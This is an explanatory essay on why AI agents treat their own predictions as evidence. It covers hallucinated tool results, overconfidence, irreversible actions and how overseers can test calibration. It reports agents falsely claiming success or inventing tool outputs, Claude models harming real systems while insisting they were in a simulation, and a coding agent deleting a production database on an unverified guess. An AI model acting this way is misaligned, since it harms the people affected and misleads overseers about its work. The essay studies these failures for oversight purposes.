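*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) describes an error that can arise when a model trained to predict an expert starts acting in the expert's place. Suppose one of two boxes holds a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the box with the prize. The model is trained on recordings that show which box the expert opened and what was inside, but not what the expert knew.

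In every recording, the opened box contains the prize. The model correctly learns that if the expert opens a box, the prize is in it. But when the model has to act, it has no information about the boxes and picks one at random. If it then treats its own choice like the expert's, it predicts with certainty that the prize is in whichever box it picked. Ortega and colleagues call this *self-delusion*.

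Let θ be the location of the prize. Treating the action a as evidence gives

P(prize | a) = Σ P(prize | θ, a) × P(θ | a) = 1

where Σ means the sum over both possible locations. The remedy is to treat the action as an *intervention*, something the agent set without knowing θ. Researchers in causal inference write this as do(a):

P(prize | do(a)) = Σ P(prize | θ, a) × P(θ) = 1/2

The only change is that P(θ | a) becomes P(θ), because a random choice gives no information about where the prize is. The agent can still learn from what it finds in the box, since that information comes from outside the agent.

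This error can grow over several steps. Suppose engineers restart a database in 80 percent of incidents where it is at fault and in 20 percent of the others. A model starts with even odds that the database is at fault and restarts it, but the result gives no information about the cause. If the model treats its own restart as an engineer's decision, the odds rise to 4 to 1. After three such restarts they reach 64 to 1, a probability of about 98 percent, without any evidence.

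Ortega and colleagues point out that return conditioning can go wrong for the same reason. In a recording, a return of 10 is evidence that the gamble was going to win. When a developer asks for a return of 10, the model treats the request as the same kind of evidence, even though it has no bearing on whether the next gamble will win.

Treating actions as interventions requires knowing which hidden facts influenced the expert, which may not be clear from recordings of actions and results alone. The problem disappears if the agent can see everything relevant that the expert saw. Training by trial and error would also help, because an agent that opened boxes at random would find the frog half the time. Language-model agents often learn both by imitation and by trial and error, and the mathematical argument does not show how often they make this mistake.

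### Results that no tool returned

A language-model agent works from a transcript of its own words and its tools' results. Because the model predicts text, it can write a plausible tool result itself. *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (2025) uses the term *execution hallucination* for cases where an agent claims to have completed a step that it never carried out.

*Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) examined 33,583 recorded runs by 13 agents with simulated calendar, weather, medical and shopping tools. In 0 to 42.5 percent of runs, depending on the model, the agent reported a tool's result when no tool had run. The main reason was that the program connecting the models to the tools let a model write a tool call and a final answer together, then accepted the answer without running the call. The rates may therefore not hold for other programs. Stopping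 the model's output after each call would prevent this failure.

Such answers can look convincing. Three people judged a sample of the runs using only a description of each task. By majority vote, they accepted eight answers that the agent had given without running any tool.

Agents also rely on tool results that are real but incomplete. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) set up tool failures in 2,100 runs by four agents. DeepSeek-V4 presented a wrong or unsupported answer as fact in 5.5 percent of its runs, Llama-3.1-8B in 26 percent, and the other two agents in about 19 percent. In one run, a tool returned only half the rows of a sales table, and the agent reported a total revenue of $32,000 instead of $48,750. The table shows the results for five of the nine kinds of failure.

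| What the tool did | Correct answer | Wrong answer given as fact | No result claimed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returned partial data | 39.5% | 38.3% | 22.2% |
| Returned garbled data | 55.6% | 16.4% | 28.1% |
| Timed out | 60.0% | 14.7% | 25.3% |
| Refused permission | 6.6% | 15.3% | 78.1% |
| Reported a locked database | 55.3% | 6.1% | 38.6% |

A shortened table is harder to notice than a refusal because it can look complete. In 91 percent of runs where the data came back partial or garbled, the agents repeated the call no more than once. Many of these errors therefore came from accepting bad data rather than inventing it.

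Kaynar and colleagues reduced wrong answers given as fact from 17.3 to 10.8 percent by having a stronger model supervise the agent and having code compare its answers with the tools' outputs. But the code would not catch an agent that correctly added up an incomplete table, because the total would match the rows the tool returned.

Neither experiment shows how often agents reason from results they have invented. *Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (Riddell, Riddell and colleagues, 2026) lists 16 reasoning failures in open-weight models diagnosing faults in cloud software, including treating simulated or assumed tool outputs as evidence. One small model, Qwen 3 4B, could look up how the parts of the system were connected, but did so in only 23 percent of runs when it worked step by step. On the two systems tested, its top three answers included a path that the fault could have followed in 2 and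 8 percent of cases. These figures rose to 24 and 37 percent when the prompt contained the full map of connections.

In Chen and Chen's household game, the model made a similar error at the rubbish bin when it raised its rating of a useless action because of its own false prediction.

It is unclear whether more reasoning helps. In Kaynar and colleagues' experiment, removing the agents' written reasoning added 8.3 percentage points to the share of wrong answers given as fact, but *The Reasoning Trap* (2025) links training for stronger reasoning to more hallucinated tool use. The findings are compatible because the first concerns reasoning during a task and the second concerns training. *The Reasoning Trap* also tested missing tools rather than faulty ones, and counted any direct answer to a question that required the missing tool as a hallucination.

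Newer models seem better at recognising that a tool is missing. In April 2026, Anthropic reported on tests in which its models were asked to run code or read files without the tools to do so. Earlier models often wrote the tool call and an invented result, while Claude Mythos Preview consistently said that it lacked the tool. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that this later model is less likely than its predecessors to hallucinate inputs or falsely claim to have finished a task. An agent that notices a missing tool might still overlook missing rows in a table.

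A researcher could test whether a model distinguishes predictions from observations by giving it the same sentence twice, labelled once as its own prediction and once as a tool's result. If both versions changed its next action equally, the model would be treating its prediction as evidence.

### How imagining an event changes what people believe

Imagining an event can make people think it more likely. Before the 1976 US presidential election, the psychologist John Carroll asked people to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning, and they then tended to expect the result they had imagined. The review *Constructing Memory, Imagination, and Empathy* cites this study and others with similar findings.

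Explaining how an event might happen has a similar effect. Derek Koehler argued in a 1991 review that both tasks require people to assume temporarily that the event occurs. They then interpret the evidence based on that assumption and give less thought to alternatives.

The effect depends partly on how easy the event is to imagine, as the simulation heuristic predicts. In a 1985 experiment led by Steven Sherman, students who tried to imagine catching a disease with vague, hard-to-picture symptoms afterwards thought they were less likely to catch it. Imagining an event also does not always change a forecast, as Newby-Clark and colleagues found with students' worst-case stories.

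People can also come to believe that an imagined event happened. In studies of *imagination inflation*, participants rate how likely it is that various events happened to them in childhood, imagine some of the unlikely ones, then rate them all again. *Creating Memories for False Autobiographical Events in Childhood*, a systematic review, traces the term to Maryanne Garry and colleagues. In their 1996 experiment, one event was breaking a window with a hand. Of the people who imagined it, 24 percent became more confident that it had happened, compared with 12 percent of those who did not imagine it. The comparison group matters because very low ratings tend to rise on a second test even without imagining.

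*Epistemic innocence and the production of false memory beliefs* distinguishes greater confidence that an imagined event happened from a memory of it, but notes that some people do come to recall the event in full. People can also confuse actions they imagined with actions they performed, which looks much like an agent reporting a step it never took.

That likeness is mostly superficial. A person may remember an event but forget that she only imagined it. An agent's transcript usually keeps the exact words and can label which came from a tool, so the agent can make the error without forgetting anything. In Gurram's experiment, the models wrote the tool call and the answer together, and the program never supplied a real result. The experiment does not show that writing an invented result made a model more confident in it.

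Koehler's explanation may apply more closely to language models than to people. A model predicts its next words from the text so far, so a detailed story of success could make an optimistic forecast more likely. To test this, a researcher could give copies of one model the same task, have some write a success story, some a failure story and some no story, then compare their forecasts.

People sometimes treat their own actions as evidence too. In a 1984 experiment, George Quattrone and Amos Tversky had students hold an arm in very cold water before and after exercise. Between the two trials, they told some students that people with healthy hearts tolerate cold better after exercise, and told others the opposite. In the second trial, the students tended to change how long they kept their arm in the water in whichever direction suggested a healthy heart, although most denied having tried to.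 This could not make their hearts healthier, just as choosing a box at random does not put the prize inside it. But the students probably wanted good news about their health, while the model in Ortega and colleagues' example only repeats a pattern from its recordings.

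## How a biased prediction leads to a harmful action

An optimistic forecast does no extra harm if an accurate one would have led to the same choice. Suppose a successful attempt gains 1 point, a failed one costs 3, and not trying earns nothing. With a chance of success p, an attempt is worth on average

p × 1 − (1 − p) × 3

which is above zero only if p is above 75 percent. More generally, if failure costs L times what success gains, the chance of success has to exceed

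L / (1 + L)

In the software experiment described earlier, Gemini 3 Pro estimated that its finished patches had a 77 percent chance of working on average, but only 22 percent worked. An agent that trusts the 77 percent estimate expects to gain 0.08 points from an attempt, so it goes ahead. At the actual success rate of 22 percent, it loses an average of 2.12 points per attempt.

| Cost of failure | Chance of success needed | Choice at a believed 77% | Best choice at a true 22% | Average result of the agent's choice |
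|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 17% | Attempt | Attempt | +0.06 |
| 1 | 50% | Attempt | Decline | −0.56 |
| 3 | 75% | Attempt | Decline | −2.12 |
| 10 | 91% | Decline | Decline | 0 |

A biased prediction changes an agent's choice only when the chance of success needed to justify acting lies between the true chance and the chance the agent believes it has. A larger penalty for failure raises that threshold, which protects a moderately overconfident agent but not a nearly certain one. Suppose success earns 1 point. An agent that believes its chance of success is q will attempt anything where failure loses fewer than q / (1 − q) points, which is about 3.3 points at 77 percent and 99 points at 99 percent. If the true chance is 22 percent and failure loses 90 points, the agent that believes 99 percent will act and lose about 70 points on average.

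An agent can also misjudge the cost of failure, for example when its rollouts miss a rare disaster.

### Choices when failure costs money

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) tests both language models' forecasts of their own success and the choices that follow from them. In the first experiment, Llama, GPT and Claude models estimated their chance of solving each of 1,140 short Python tasks before trying it. Every model overestimated its chances, even though the prompt included a warning that a failure would be very costly. Most models' estimates still distinguished the tasks they would solve from those they would fail better than chance. The more capable Claude models were less overconfident, but the Llama and GPT models showed no such trend.

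The second experiment offered each model nine programming contracts in a row. A correct program earned $1, an incorrect one cost $1, and the model could decline. The model had an even chance of being able to do each job, so accepting everything or declining everything would earn nothing on average, while accepting only the jobs it could do would earn an average of 50 cents per contract offered. The model could see its earlier contracts and results, and was told that accepting a contract and then failing was a sign of overconfidence.

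All the models remained overconfident after nine contracts, but some made much better choices. Claude Sonnet 3.5 accepted only about half the contracts by the fifth offer, and its profits rose. The other Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also improved greatly. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its forecasts or its choices and made about zero profit. Claude Opus 4, though larger, did worse than every Sonnet model.

Most of the extra profit came from accepting fewer contracts rather than from recognising the good ones better. The average profit per contract, in dollars, is

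½ × (share of feasible jobs accepted − share of infeasible jobs accepted)

A model that accepts 90 percent of the feasible jobs and 80 percent of the infeasible ones earns 5 cents per contract. If it becomes stricter and accepts 65 percent of the feasible jobs and 35 percent of the infeasible ones, it earns 15 cents per contract, even if it ranks the jobs as before. An agent with weak discrimination can therefore gain a lot by raising its standard for acting.

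### Whether the forecast drives the choice

Barkan and colleagues describe the models' choices as approximately rational given their forecasts. At each level of past profit, a model nearly always accepted contracts above a single cut-off and declined those below it. The cut-offs implied that the models were *risk averse*, meaning they would risk a dollar to win a dollar only if the odds were better than even. This caution partly offset their overconfidence.

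The consistent cut-offs are the main evidence for this claim. Barkan and colleagues also calculated how much each model seemed to value each level of wealth. They found that every model preferred more money to less, but their equation gives that result for any cut-offs between 0 and 100 percent, so it could not have shown a model to be irrational. Each model gave its forecast and decision in the same reply, which may have made them agree more.

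A different experiment found that models largely ignored the stakes. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on difficult questions that they could answer or decline. A correct answer earned 1 point, and a wrong one lost between 0.1 and 100 points. At a penalty of 10, a model should answer only if it is at least 91 percent sure. The models kept answering almost every question, and telling them to use their confidence when deciding made almost no difference.

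On the hardest set of questions, with penalties of 10 or more, GPT-5-nano was 51 percent confident on average, yet its choices matched the threshold rule only 19 percent of the time. Software that applied the rule to the model's stated confidence would have removed nearly all its losses. But a program that declined every question would have lost nothing, and none of the ten models would have done better than that even with the rule, so the reduction in losses doesn't show that the confidence scores were informative.

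The two experiments are compatible. Barkan and colleagues never varied the payment or the penalty, so their models could apply one threshold without adjusting it to the stakes. They also asked for a decision before the model had written any code, whereas a model given a question may simply answer it. If models do ignore the stakes, correcting their forecasts will not be enough, and a developer would have to enforce the threshold separately.

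### Long runs and late recognition

A long task gives an agent more chances to notice that a forecast was wrong. In their third experiment, Barkan and colleagues gave ten models 499 software repairs from SWE-bench Verified, with up to 70 tool calls for each. After every call, the model estimated its chance of success. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Their confidence rose quickly on tasks they would complete, which at first made their estimates better at distinguishing successes from failures, but then it rose slowly on tasks they would fail too. Only GPT-4o became much less overconfident. Models that reasoned at length before acting did no better than the others.

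These models date from 2025 or earlier, and not all models show the pattern. The newer coding models that Kaddour and colleagues tested became less confident as they worked. But the agents in the budget experiment also recognised failure late.

Records of failed runs suggest that the decisive mistake usually comes early. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) locates this step in 47 coding runs. It came a median of 28 percent of the way through, and in 35 runs it came no later than the agent's first edit. The run became unrecoverable a median of six steps later. An agent that recognises failure near the end has therefore often missed the short period when it could have recovered.

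In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) had copies of Claude annotate 95 failed runs, mostly by teams of agents answering research questions. In 72 percent of them, the record contradicted the mistaken belief before the run failed. In 88 percent of those cases, no agent acted on the contradiction. Agents that did respond to a problem sometimes made a new plan, but no response removed the original error.

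In another reported case, an agent had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner for a file location. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner" instead of looking him up, sent the question to somebody else, and then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for Alex's reply. More replanning would not have helped while the agent believed that Alex had received the question.

Wang and colleagues studied only failed runs, so they cannot tell how often agents use contrary evidence to recover from an error. Only 31 percent of these runs contained a warning from an agent or tool, so in most of them the problem was noticing the error rather than responding to it.

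### Actions that cannot be undone

A wrong forecast does less harm when the agent can undo the action. If an undo reduced the loss from failure from 3 points to 0.1, the minimum chance of success that justifies acting would fall from 75 to 9 percent, and an agent with a 22 percent chance would be right to try. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) points out that an early irreversible step can also rule out later corrections, so its downside includes everything it prevents the agent from doing afterwards.

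*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents sometimes took such a step before checking whether the rest of the plan was possible. Asked to cancel a flight and rebook a window seat on the next departure, some agents cancelled first, found no suitable seat, and then told the traveller that the rebooking had failed. They could have looked for a seat first with almost no effort.

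One test contains 263 pairs of nearly identical tasks. The agent should carry out one task in each pair, but stop or ask for clarification in the other because of a single change, such as two records that give different dates for the same document. An agent gets credit for a pair only if it handles both tasks correctly. Acting at random would score at most 25 percent. The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 59.5 percent, and 13 scored below 50 percent. Models that were better at completing tasks were not reliably better at stopping when they should.

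These failures may have causes other than optimistic forecasts. The traveller's instruction mentioned the cancellation first, so a model might have followed that order without predicting whether a seat would be available.

### Many agents with the same error

Developers often have several agents check each other's work, which helps less when the agents make the same mistakes. Suppose each agent wrongly approves 20 percent of the harmful actions it reviews. Three agents with independent errors would all approve only 0.8 percent of them, but three with identical errors would all approve 20 percent.

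*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measures this for forecasts. Errors by agents running the same model had an average correlation of 0.68. If ρ is the average correlation, N agents are worth about

N / (1 + (N − 1) × ρ)

independent ones. Ten agents running one model were therefore worth about 1.4 independent forecasters, and ten running different models about 2.2. A market of ten honest agents with the same model was right 68 percent of the time, no better than a single agent at 70 percent.

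Using models from different companies may not solve the problem. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82. But some of this correlation would exist without any shared bias. The error was the stated probability minus the outcome, so even three excellent forecasters would err in the same direction on a surprising event.

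Questions with known answers provide better evidence. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) cites two studies in which models from different providers chose the same wrong answer more often than they would by chance. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that this overlap is greater among larger models and among those from the same company.

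Shared errors also concentrate the damage. Suppose 1,000 agents each serve a different customer, and each has an independent 1 percent chance of deleting its customer's data. About 10 customers will lose their data. If all the agents would make the same mistake in the same circumstances, the average is still 10 customers, but there is a 1 percent chance that all 1,000 lose their data at once.

### Testing an action before taking it

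An agent often doesn't need an accurate forecast, because it can test an action with little effort. A programmer who wrongly expects a patch to work can run the tests, read the error and try again. In the opening example, a perfect test would let the agent abandon every bad attempt, which would turn an average loss of 2.12 points into a gain of 0.22, minus the points lost by running the test. Easy testing is probably the main reason agents with poor forecasts can still be useful programmers.

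But overconfidence makes the test look less valuable. The test saves 3 points whenever the attempt would have failed. An agent that puts the chance of success at 77 percent expects failure 23 percent of the time, so it will give up at most 0.69 points to run the test. An agent that puts the chance at 99 percent will give up at most 0.03. If the true chance of success is 22 percent, the test is worth 2.34 points to both.

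Testing also works only when failures are visible. In *Look Before You Leap*, Althoubi (2026) studied actions that have the wrong effect without producing an error message, and built programs that check an action before it runs. One caught 95.8 percent of invalid computer commands but also rejected 10 percent of valid ones. Such a check cannot catch a valid command run on the wrong database.

Even a visible error can be ambiguous. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) distinguishes temporary faults, such as a command that fails once, from persistent ones, such as a disk the agent doesn't have permission to change. The agent should try again after a temporary fault but ask for help with a persistent one. An agent that expects success may keep retrying in both cases.

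### Agents that do not use the simulator they have

A simulator lets an agent test an irreversible action before taking it, but only if the agent calls the simulator. In the game and robot tasks that Qian and colleagues used, GPT-5 called the simulator at least once in 21 percent of cases, GPT-4o in 18 percent, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B in 7 percent. Within the GPT series, the smaller models called it more often than the larger ones.

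Llama-4-Maverick used the simulator in almost every case, yet its average success rate fell from 35 to 27 percent. When all the models were forced to simulate before each action, their average performance fell on every task. The simulator's predictions were accurate in these tasks, but some models kept replanning without making progress. In visual questions, where a less reliable video model made the predictions, models often used it to confirm a single guess instead of comparing several possibilities.

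One exception was a game about crossing a frozen lake without falling in, where GPT-5's success rate rose from 77 to 89 percent with access to the simulator. The experiment did not measure whether simulation prevented serious mistakes.

An agent that never simulates can cause the same damage as one that simulates too optimistically. An agent might delete a file because it wrongly predicted that nobody needed it, or because it made no prediction at all. Investigators who see only the deletion cannot tell which was the cause.

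### Models that explained away signs of the real world

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models took harmful actions on real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The instructions described each exercise as a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the models connected. In two of the three incidents Anthropic examined closely, the models mostly maintained that their environment was simulated despite strong evidence that it was real.

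In the assessment, separate copies of Claude Mythos 5, shown each tool result by itself, judged 79 percent of the results to come from real systems. During the run, the model clearly treated only 1 percent as real, described 72 percent as part of the simulation, and did not address the question for the rest. When real companies' security scanners responded to its actions, it took them for scripted parts of the exercise.

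Some difference would be reasonable, because only the model in the run, not the separate copies, had been told that it had no internet access. But signs that it did have access accumulated over hundreds of actions. Anthropic also stopped the recorded run at many points to ask the model whether its actions might affect real systems. The model acknowledged this possibility most often soon after it had committed to its plan, in about 88 percent of answers. Within the next 180 actions, that share fell to about 15 percent, though the model had learned little in that time to justify greater confidence.

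If the model falsely believed that nothing was real, harmful consequences would look impossible to it, which is a severe form of leaving out a branch. But this belief may not have caused the behaviour. Anthropic replayed the run from just before the model committed to its plan, and added signs that the systems were real. The model then said that they might be real in about 88 percent of replays, up from about 11 percent, but it still went ahead in roughly 45 percent, about as often as before. It abandoned its original route only when told explicitly that the connection led to the public internet. The model may therefore have adopted the belief partly to justify a plan it was already following.

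An internal research model's actions depended more strongly on whether it believed the systems around it were real. Near the end of its run, it recognised a real company's name and stopped. When Anthropic replayed that moment, the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5 percent of the time. Adding a statement to its reasoning that the systems were real raised this rate to 100 percent, and adding one that they were simulated lowered it to zero. This is better evidence that the model's belief about its surroundings affected its actions, although a sentence placed in a model's own reasoning may influence it more than ordinary evidence would.

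Claude Opus 4.7 made a different mistake, about what it was allowed to do rather than whether its actions had real effects. It recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed the company was part of the exercise because it shared a name with the fictional target.

The models' earlier actions also seemed to make them more likely to continue. A reminder to stay within the task made Mythos 5 stop in 90 percent of replays when it came immediately before the next action, but in only 40 percent when three of the model's own turns intervened. This suggests a tendency to continue that does not depend on any prediction.

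In July, Anthropic reported that the models appeared to act as they did because they believed the targets were simulated. In September, it wrote that it should not have drawn such a strong conclusion from the models' own statements. Its tests of the models' internal activity gave only weak evidence of unstated doubts.

### A database deleted on a guess

In 2026, the coding tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database of the company PocketOS. It was working on a routine task in *staging*, a separate environment for testing changes, when it ran into a problem with its login credentials. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's cloud provider, but the volume also contained the live customer data.

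Abdelwahab confirms the main events in Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The agent found an access token on the user's computer that gave it control of everything in the account. Users could reverse deletions made on Railway's website for 48 hours, but the agent used an older programming interface that deleted the volume immediately, with no way to undo it. Railway later recovered the data and added the 48-hour delay to that interface.

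The agent's mistaken prediction is harder to establish. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that when the founder asked the agent why it had deleted the database, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and added, "I didn't verify." Futurism noted that the founder's account relies heavily on this self-diagnosis. The agent wrote it after the deletion, when the outcome was known, so it could have produced a plausible explanation whether or not it had made that guess beforehand.

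Abdelwahab likewise suggests that agents often misunderstand the difference between staging and production, but Railway's records contain only the request and its result. To test that explanation, investigators could replay the run from just before the deletion and tell the agent that the volume was shared with production. If the agent no longer deleted the volume, its ignorance of that fact would be a likely cause. If it still deleted the volume, a wrong prediction probably didn't cause the deletion.

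## How overseers can detect biased simulation

Nobody recorded a prediction from the agent that deleted PocketOS's database before it acted, so its expectations can't now be established. An overseer, meaning a person or program that checks an agent's work, can avoid this problem by asking for predictions in advance and comparing them with the results. The comparison shows whether an agent is too optimistic, but seldom why. To find the cause, the overseer has to change something, such as the action, the environment or the set of plans under comparison.

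### Scoring predictions against results

The overseer first defines success for each task and asks the agent to estimate its chance of achieving it. The overseer stores the estimate where the agent can't edit it, lets the agent work, then has a person or a test program judge the result, because the agent's own report isn't reliable enough. Lia and Roy Dipta (2026), in *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents*, tested 16 models on tasks in simulated everyday apps. In 27 percent of ordinary runs, the agent reported success on an unfinished task or claimed an action it had never taken.

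In this invented record, two agents make forecasts for the same five tasks and get the same results.

| Task | Agent A's forecast | Agent B's forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 40% | Success |
| 2 | 90% | 40% | Success |
| 3 | 90% | 40% | Failure |
| 4 | 70% | 40% | Failure |
| 5 | 70% | 40% | Failure |

Agent A predicted an 82 percent success rate on average but succeeded 40 percent of the time, so its optimism gap is 42 points, compared with zero for Agent B.

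To calculate the calibration error, we group A's forecasts by the probability it gave. A gave three tasks a 90 percent chance of success, and 67 percent of them succeeded, a difference of 23 points. It gave two tasks a 70 percent chance, and neither succeeded, a difference of 70 points. The average difference, weighted by the number of tasks in each group, is 42 points, so the calibration error is 0.42. This equals A's optimism gap because A's forecasts were too high in both groups. If they had been too high in one group and too low in the other, the errors would have partly cancelled in the optimism gap but not in the calibration error.

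The *Brier score* is the average squared difference between forecast and result, counting success as 1 and failure as 0. Lower is better. For A it is

(0.01 + 0.01 + 0.81 + 0.49 + 0.49) / 5 ≈ 0.36

and for B it is 0.24.

To calculate the AUROC, the overseer pairs every success with every failure, which gives six pairs here. A gave the success a higher forecast than the failure in four pairs and the same forecast in two. Ties count as half, so A's AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. B's is 0.5, because all its forecasts are the same.

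B therefore does better on three of the four measures, although its forecasts can't help anyone decide which task to decline. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) describes a standard way to split the Brier score that explains this:

Brier score = miscalibration − separation + base-rate term

The base-rate term depends only on how often the agent succeeds, and is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 for both agents. A has a miscalibration of about 0.23 and a separation of about 0.11, while both are zero for B. Replacing A's 90 percent forecasts with 67 percent and its 70 percent forecasts with zero would remove the miscalibration and lower its Brier score to 0.13, compared with B's 0.24. With real data, the overseer would have to check this correction on new tasks.

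### How many tasks the record needs

Five tasks are far too few for a real test. If an agent succeeds at a rate s on n independent tasks, the standard error of its measured success rate is √(s(1 − s)/n). For an optimism gap of g to equal two standard errors, the overseer needs

n = 4s(1 − s) / g²

At a success rate of 35 percent, a gap of 5 points requires

4 × 0.35 × 0.65 / 0.05² = 364 tasks

Detecting a gap of 20 points takes 23 tasks, and a gap of 1 point takes 9,100. The 100 software tasks that Kaddour and colleagues used were more than enough to detect gaps above 30 points, but too few to detect a gap of 5.

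With 364 tasks, overseers have only about a 50 percent chance of detecting a true gap of 5 points, because the measured gap will fall below 5 by chance about half the time. Raising the chance of detection to 80 percent takes about 730 tasks. The formula also assumes that the tasks are independent, so running one task 364 times is no substitute for running 364 different tasks.

Forecasts at every step provide more data but can make an agent's foresight look better than it is. In Hathidara's three text environments, a formula that ignored the agent's stated confidence and used only the step number and the length of the agent's output reached an AUROC of 0.79 to 0.86. In the live household tasks, the untrained agent succeeded in 20 percent of attempts, but those attempts contained only 6 percent of all steps because failed attempts went on longer. A late step therefore usually belongs to a failure.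 Comparing only forecasts made at the same step removes the advantage of knowing the step number.

When a planner predicts a total reward, the record must also cover the same period. Younger left out plans from the last 299 steps of each episode because too much of their predicted reward would have come after the recording stopped.

### Changing the action and predicting again

An optimism gap may mean that the model expects success whatever the agent does. An overseer can check this with paired actions, as in the robot experiments. The overseer alters a working action so that it should fail, has the model predict the results of both versions, and then carries out both. If the original works and the altered version fails, the model's two predictions can form four possible patterns.

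| Prediction for the working action | Prediction for the failing action | What the model did |
|---|---|---|
| Success | Failure | Told the actions apart |
| Success | Success | Made a false success prediction |
| Failure | Failure | Made a false failure prediction |
| Failure | Success | Got them the wrong way round |

A model that usually predicts the same result for both actions is not using the difference between them. If that result is mostly success, as in many of the robot models described earlier, the model is also optimistic.

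*Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* (2026) describes such a model as behaving more like a video generator than a controllable simulator. It distinguishes this fault from two others that could produce the same wrong prediction. The model may misrepresent the starting image before it predicts anything, which an overseer can check by having it reproduce that image. It may also go wrong later in a rollout, for example by making the ball in the video game Pong jump back into play after a point. An overseer can check for this by finding the step at which the rollout departs from a recording.

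The test covers only the alterations that someone thought of. A model could pass by learning that clumsy-looking movements fail, yet not predict when a graceful-looking movement will fail.

### Planting hazards

Many dangerous branches are too rare to turn up in an ordinary test, so an overseer has to add them. Lia and Roy Dipta did this with 618 tasks in a simulated world of nine apps. For each task, they built a version without hazards, versions with one hazard each, and a version with every hazard that suited the task, up to four. The instruction and the correct final state stayed the same, so any drop in performance came from the hazards.

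One hazard was a server error that did not show whether a request had gone through. An agent that sends a payment again without checking has ignored the possibility that the first payment succeeded. This hazard caused the weaker models to fail 34 percent of the tasks they otherwise passed, more than any other hazard did. For the strongest models, the most harmful hazard was a message from another person that contradicted the user, such as a friend's email proposing a different password. It caused them to fail 55 percent of the tasks they otherwise passed. With all the hazards present, the average pass rate across the 16 models fell from 69.5 to 31.3 percent, and the share of runs in which the agent falsely claimed success rose from 27 to 61 percent.

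These failures show what the agents did but not what they expected to happen. An agent that used the friend's password may have predicted the result correctly but misjudged whose instructions to follow. To test the agent's simulation, the overseer would have to ask it, just before it acts, what it expects to happen.

Lia and Roy Dipta also recorded whether each hazard's text had reached the agent, since an agent that never opens the friend's email hasn't shown that it can handle the hazard. They confirmed that an agent that did nothing would fail every task, and they tested their grading program on 21 runs with known results, all of which it classified correctly.

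### What a clean record is worth

If an agent misses a hazard with probability m, the chance that it misses none in n independent trials is (1 − m)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of m at which this chance falls to 5 percent:

m = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

Zero misses in 20 trials are compatible with a miss rate of up to 14 percent, and zero misses in 300 trials with a rate of up to 1 percent. By the same calculation, the grading program's 21 correct results would be compatible with an error rate of up to 13 percent, even if the runs had been a random sample.

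Planting hazards in test tasks lets an overseer support much stronger claims with a practical number of trials. Suppose one task in 1,000 contains a certain hazard, and an overseer wants to show that the agent mishandles it in no more than one task in 10,000. With ordinary tasks, the overseer would need about 30,000 without a failure. With planted hazards, the overseer only needs to show that the agent misses at most one hazard in ten, which takes about 30 trials without a failure. However, the overseer has to know how often the hazard occurs in real use, and the planted version has to be as hard to notice as the real one.

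*Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) describes a test that produced no false signals in 20 components, which puts the upper bound on its false-signal rate at 13.9 percent. Counting each component separately under each operating condition gives no false signals in 54 trials and reduces the bound to 5.4 percent. The 5.4 percent figure is justified only if a component's results under different conditions are independent.

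Published results don't always allow even this calculation. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) compared test results from AI developers. An OpenAI figure came from repeated runs of one task, an Anthropic figure was a count of tasks with 30 attempts each, and a Google figure was a count of challenges with 5 to 30 attempts. A reported rate of 0 percent could also be a small rate rounded down.

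*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) proves that no practical number of clean trials is informative about very rare harms, because a slightly dangerous agent would very probably produce the same record as a safe one. A stricter definition of failure can help. For example, Lia and Roy Dipta counted an agent as failing if it repeated a request without checking, even when nothing happened twice. These near misses are more common than double payments, so an overseer needs fewer trials to find them.

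An agent in use may also get many attempts at something it failed to do in a short test. Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, worked out what follows when an agent has failed all ten tries at each of four stages of a dangerous task. If its chance of passing each stage is a small number p, its chance of finishing within B attempts is about

B × p⁴

when every failure sends it back to the start, and about

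(B × p)⁴ / 24

when it keeps its progress. At 97.5 percent confidence, the same test record keeps the chance of finishing below 1 percent for 169 attempts in the first case but only 10 in the second. An overseer who ignores saved progress could therefore greatly overestimate how long the agent can safely run.

### Comparing chosen and unchosen plans

An optimism gap on the plans an agent carries out can have two sources. The model may overrate plans in general, or the planner may have picked the ones that the model happened to overrate (the optimizer's curse and model exploitation). To tell these apart, an overseer can run a random sample of the rejected plans in a simulator or a restored copy of the environment, and compare their average prediction error with that of the plans the agent carried out. The numbers below are invented.

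| Cause | Unchosen plans | Chosen plans |
|---|---|---|
| General optimism | 2 points too high | 2 points too high |
| Selection or exploitation | About right | 2 points too high |
| Both | 2 points too high | 4 points too high |

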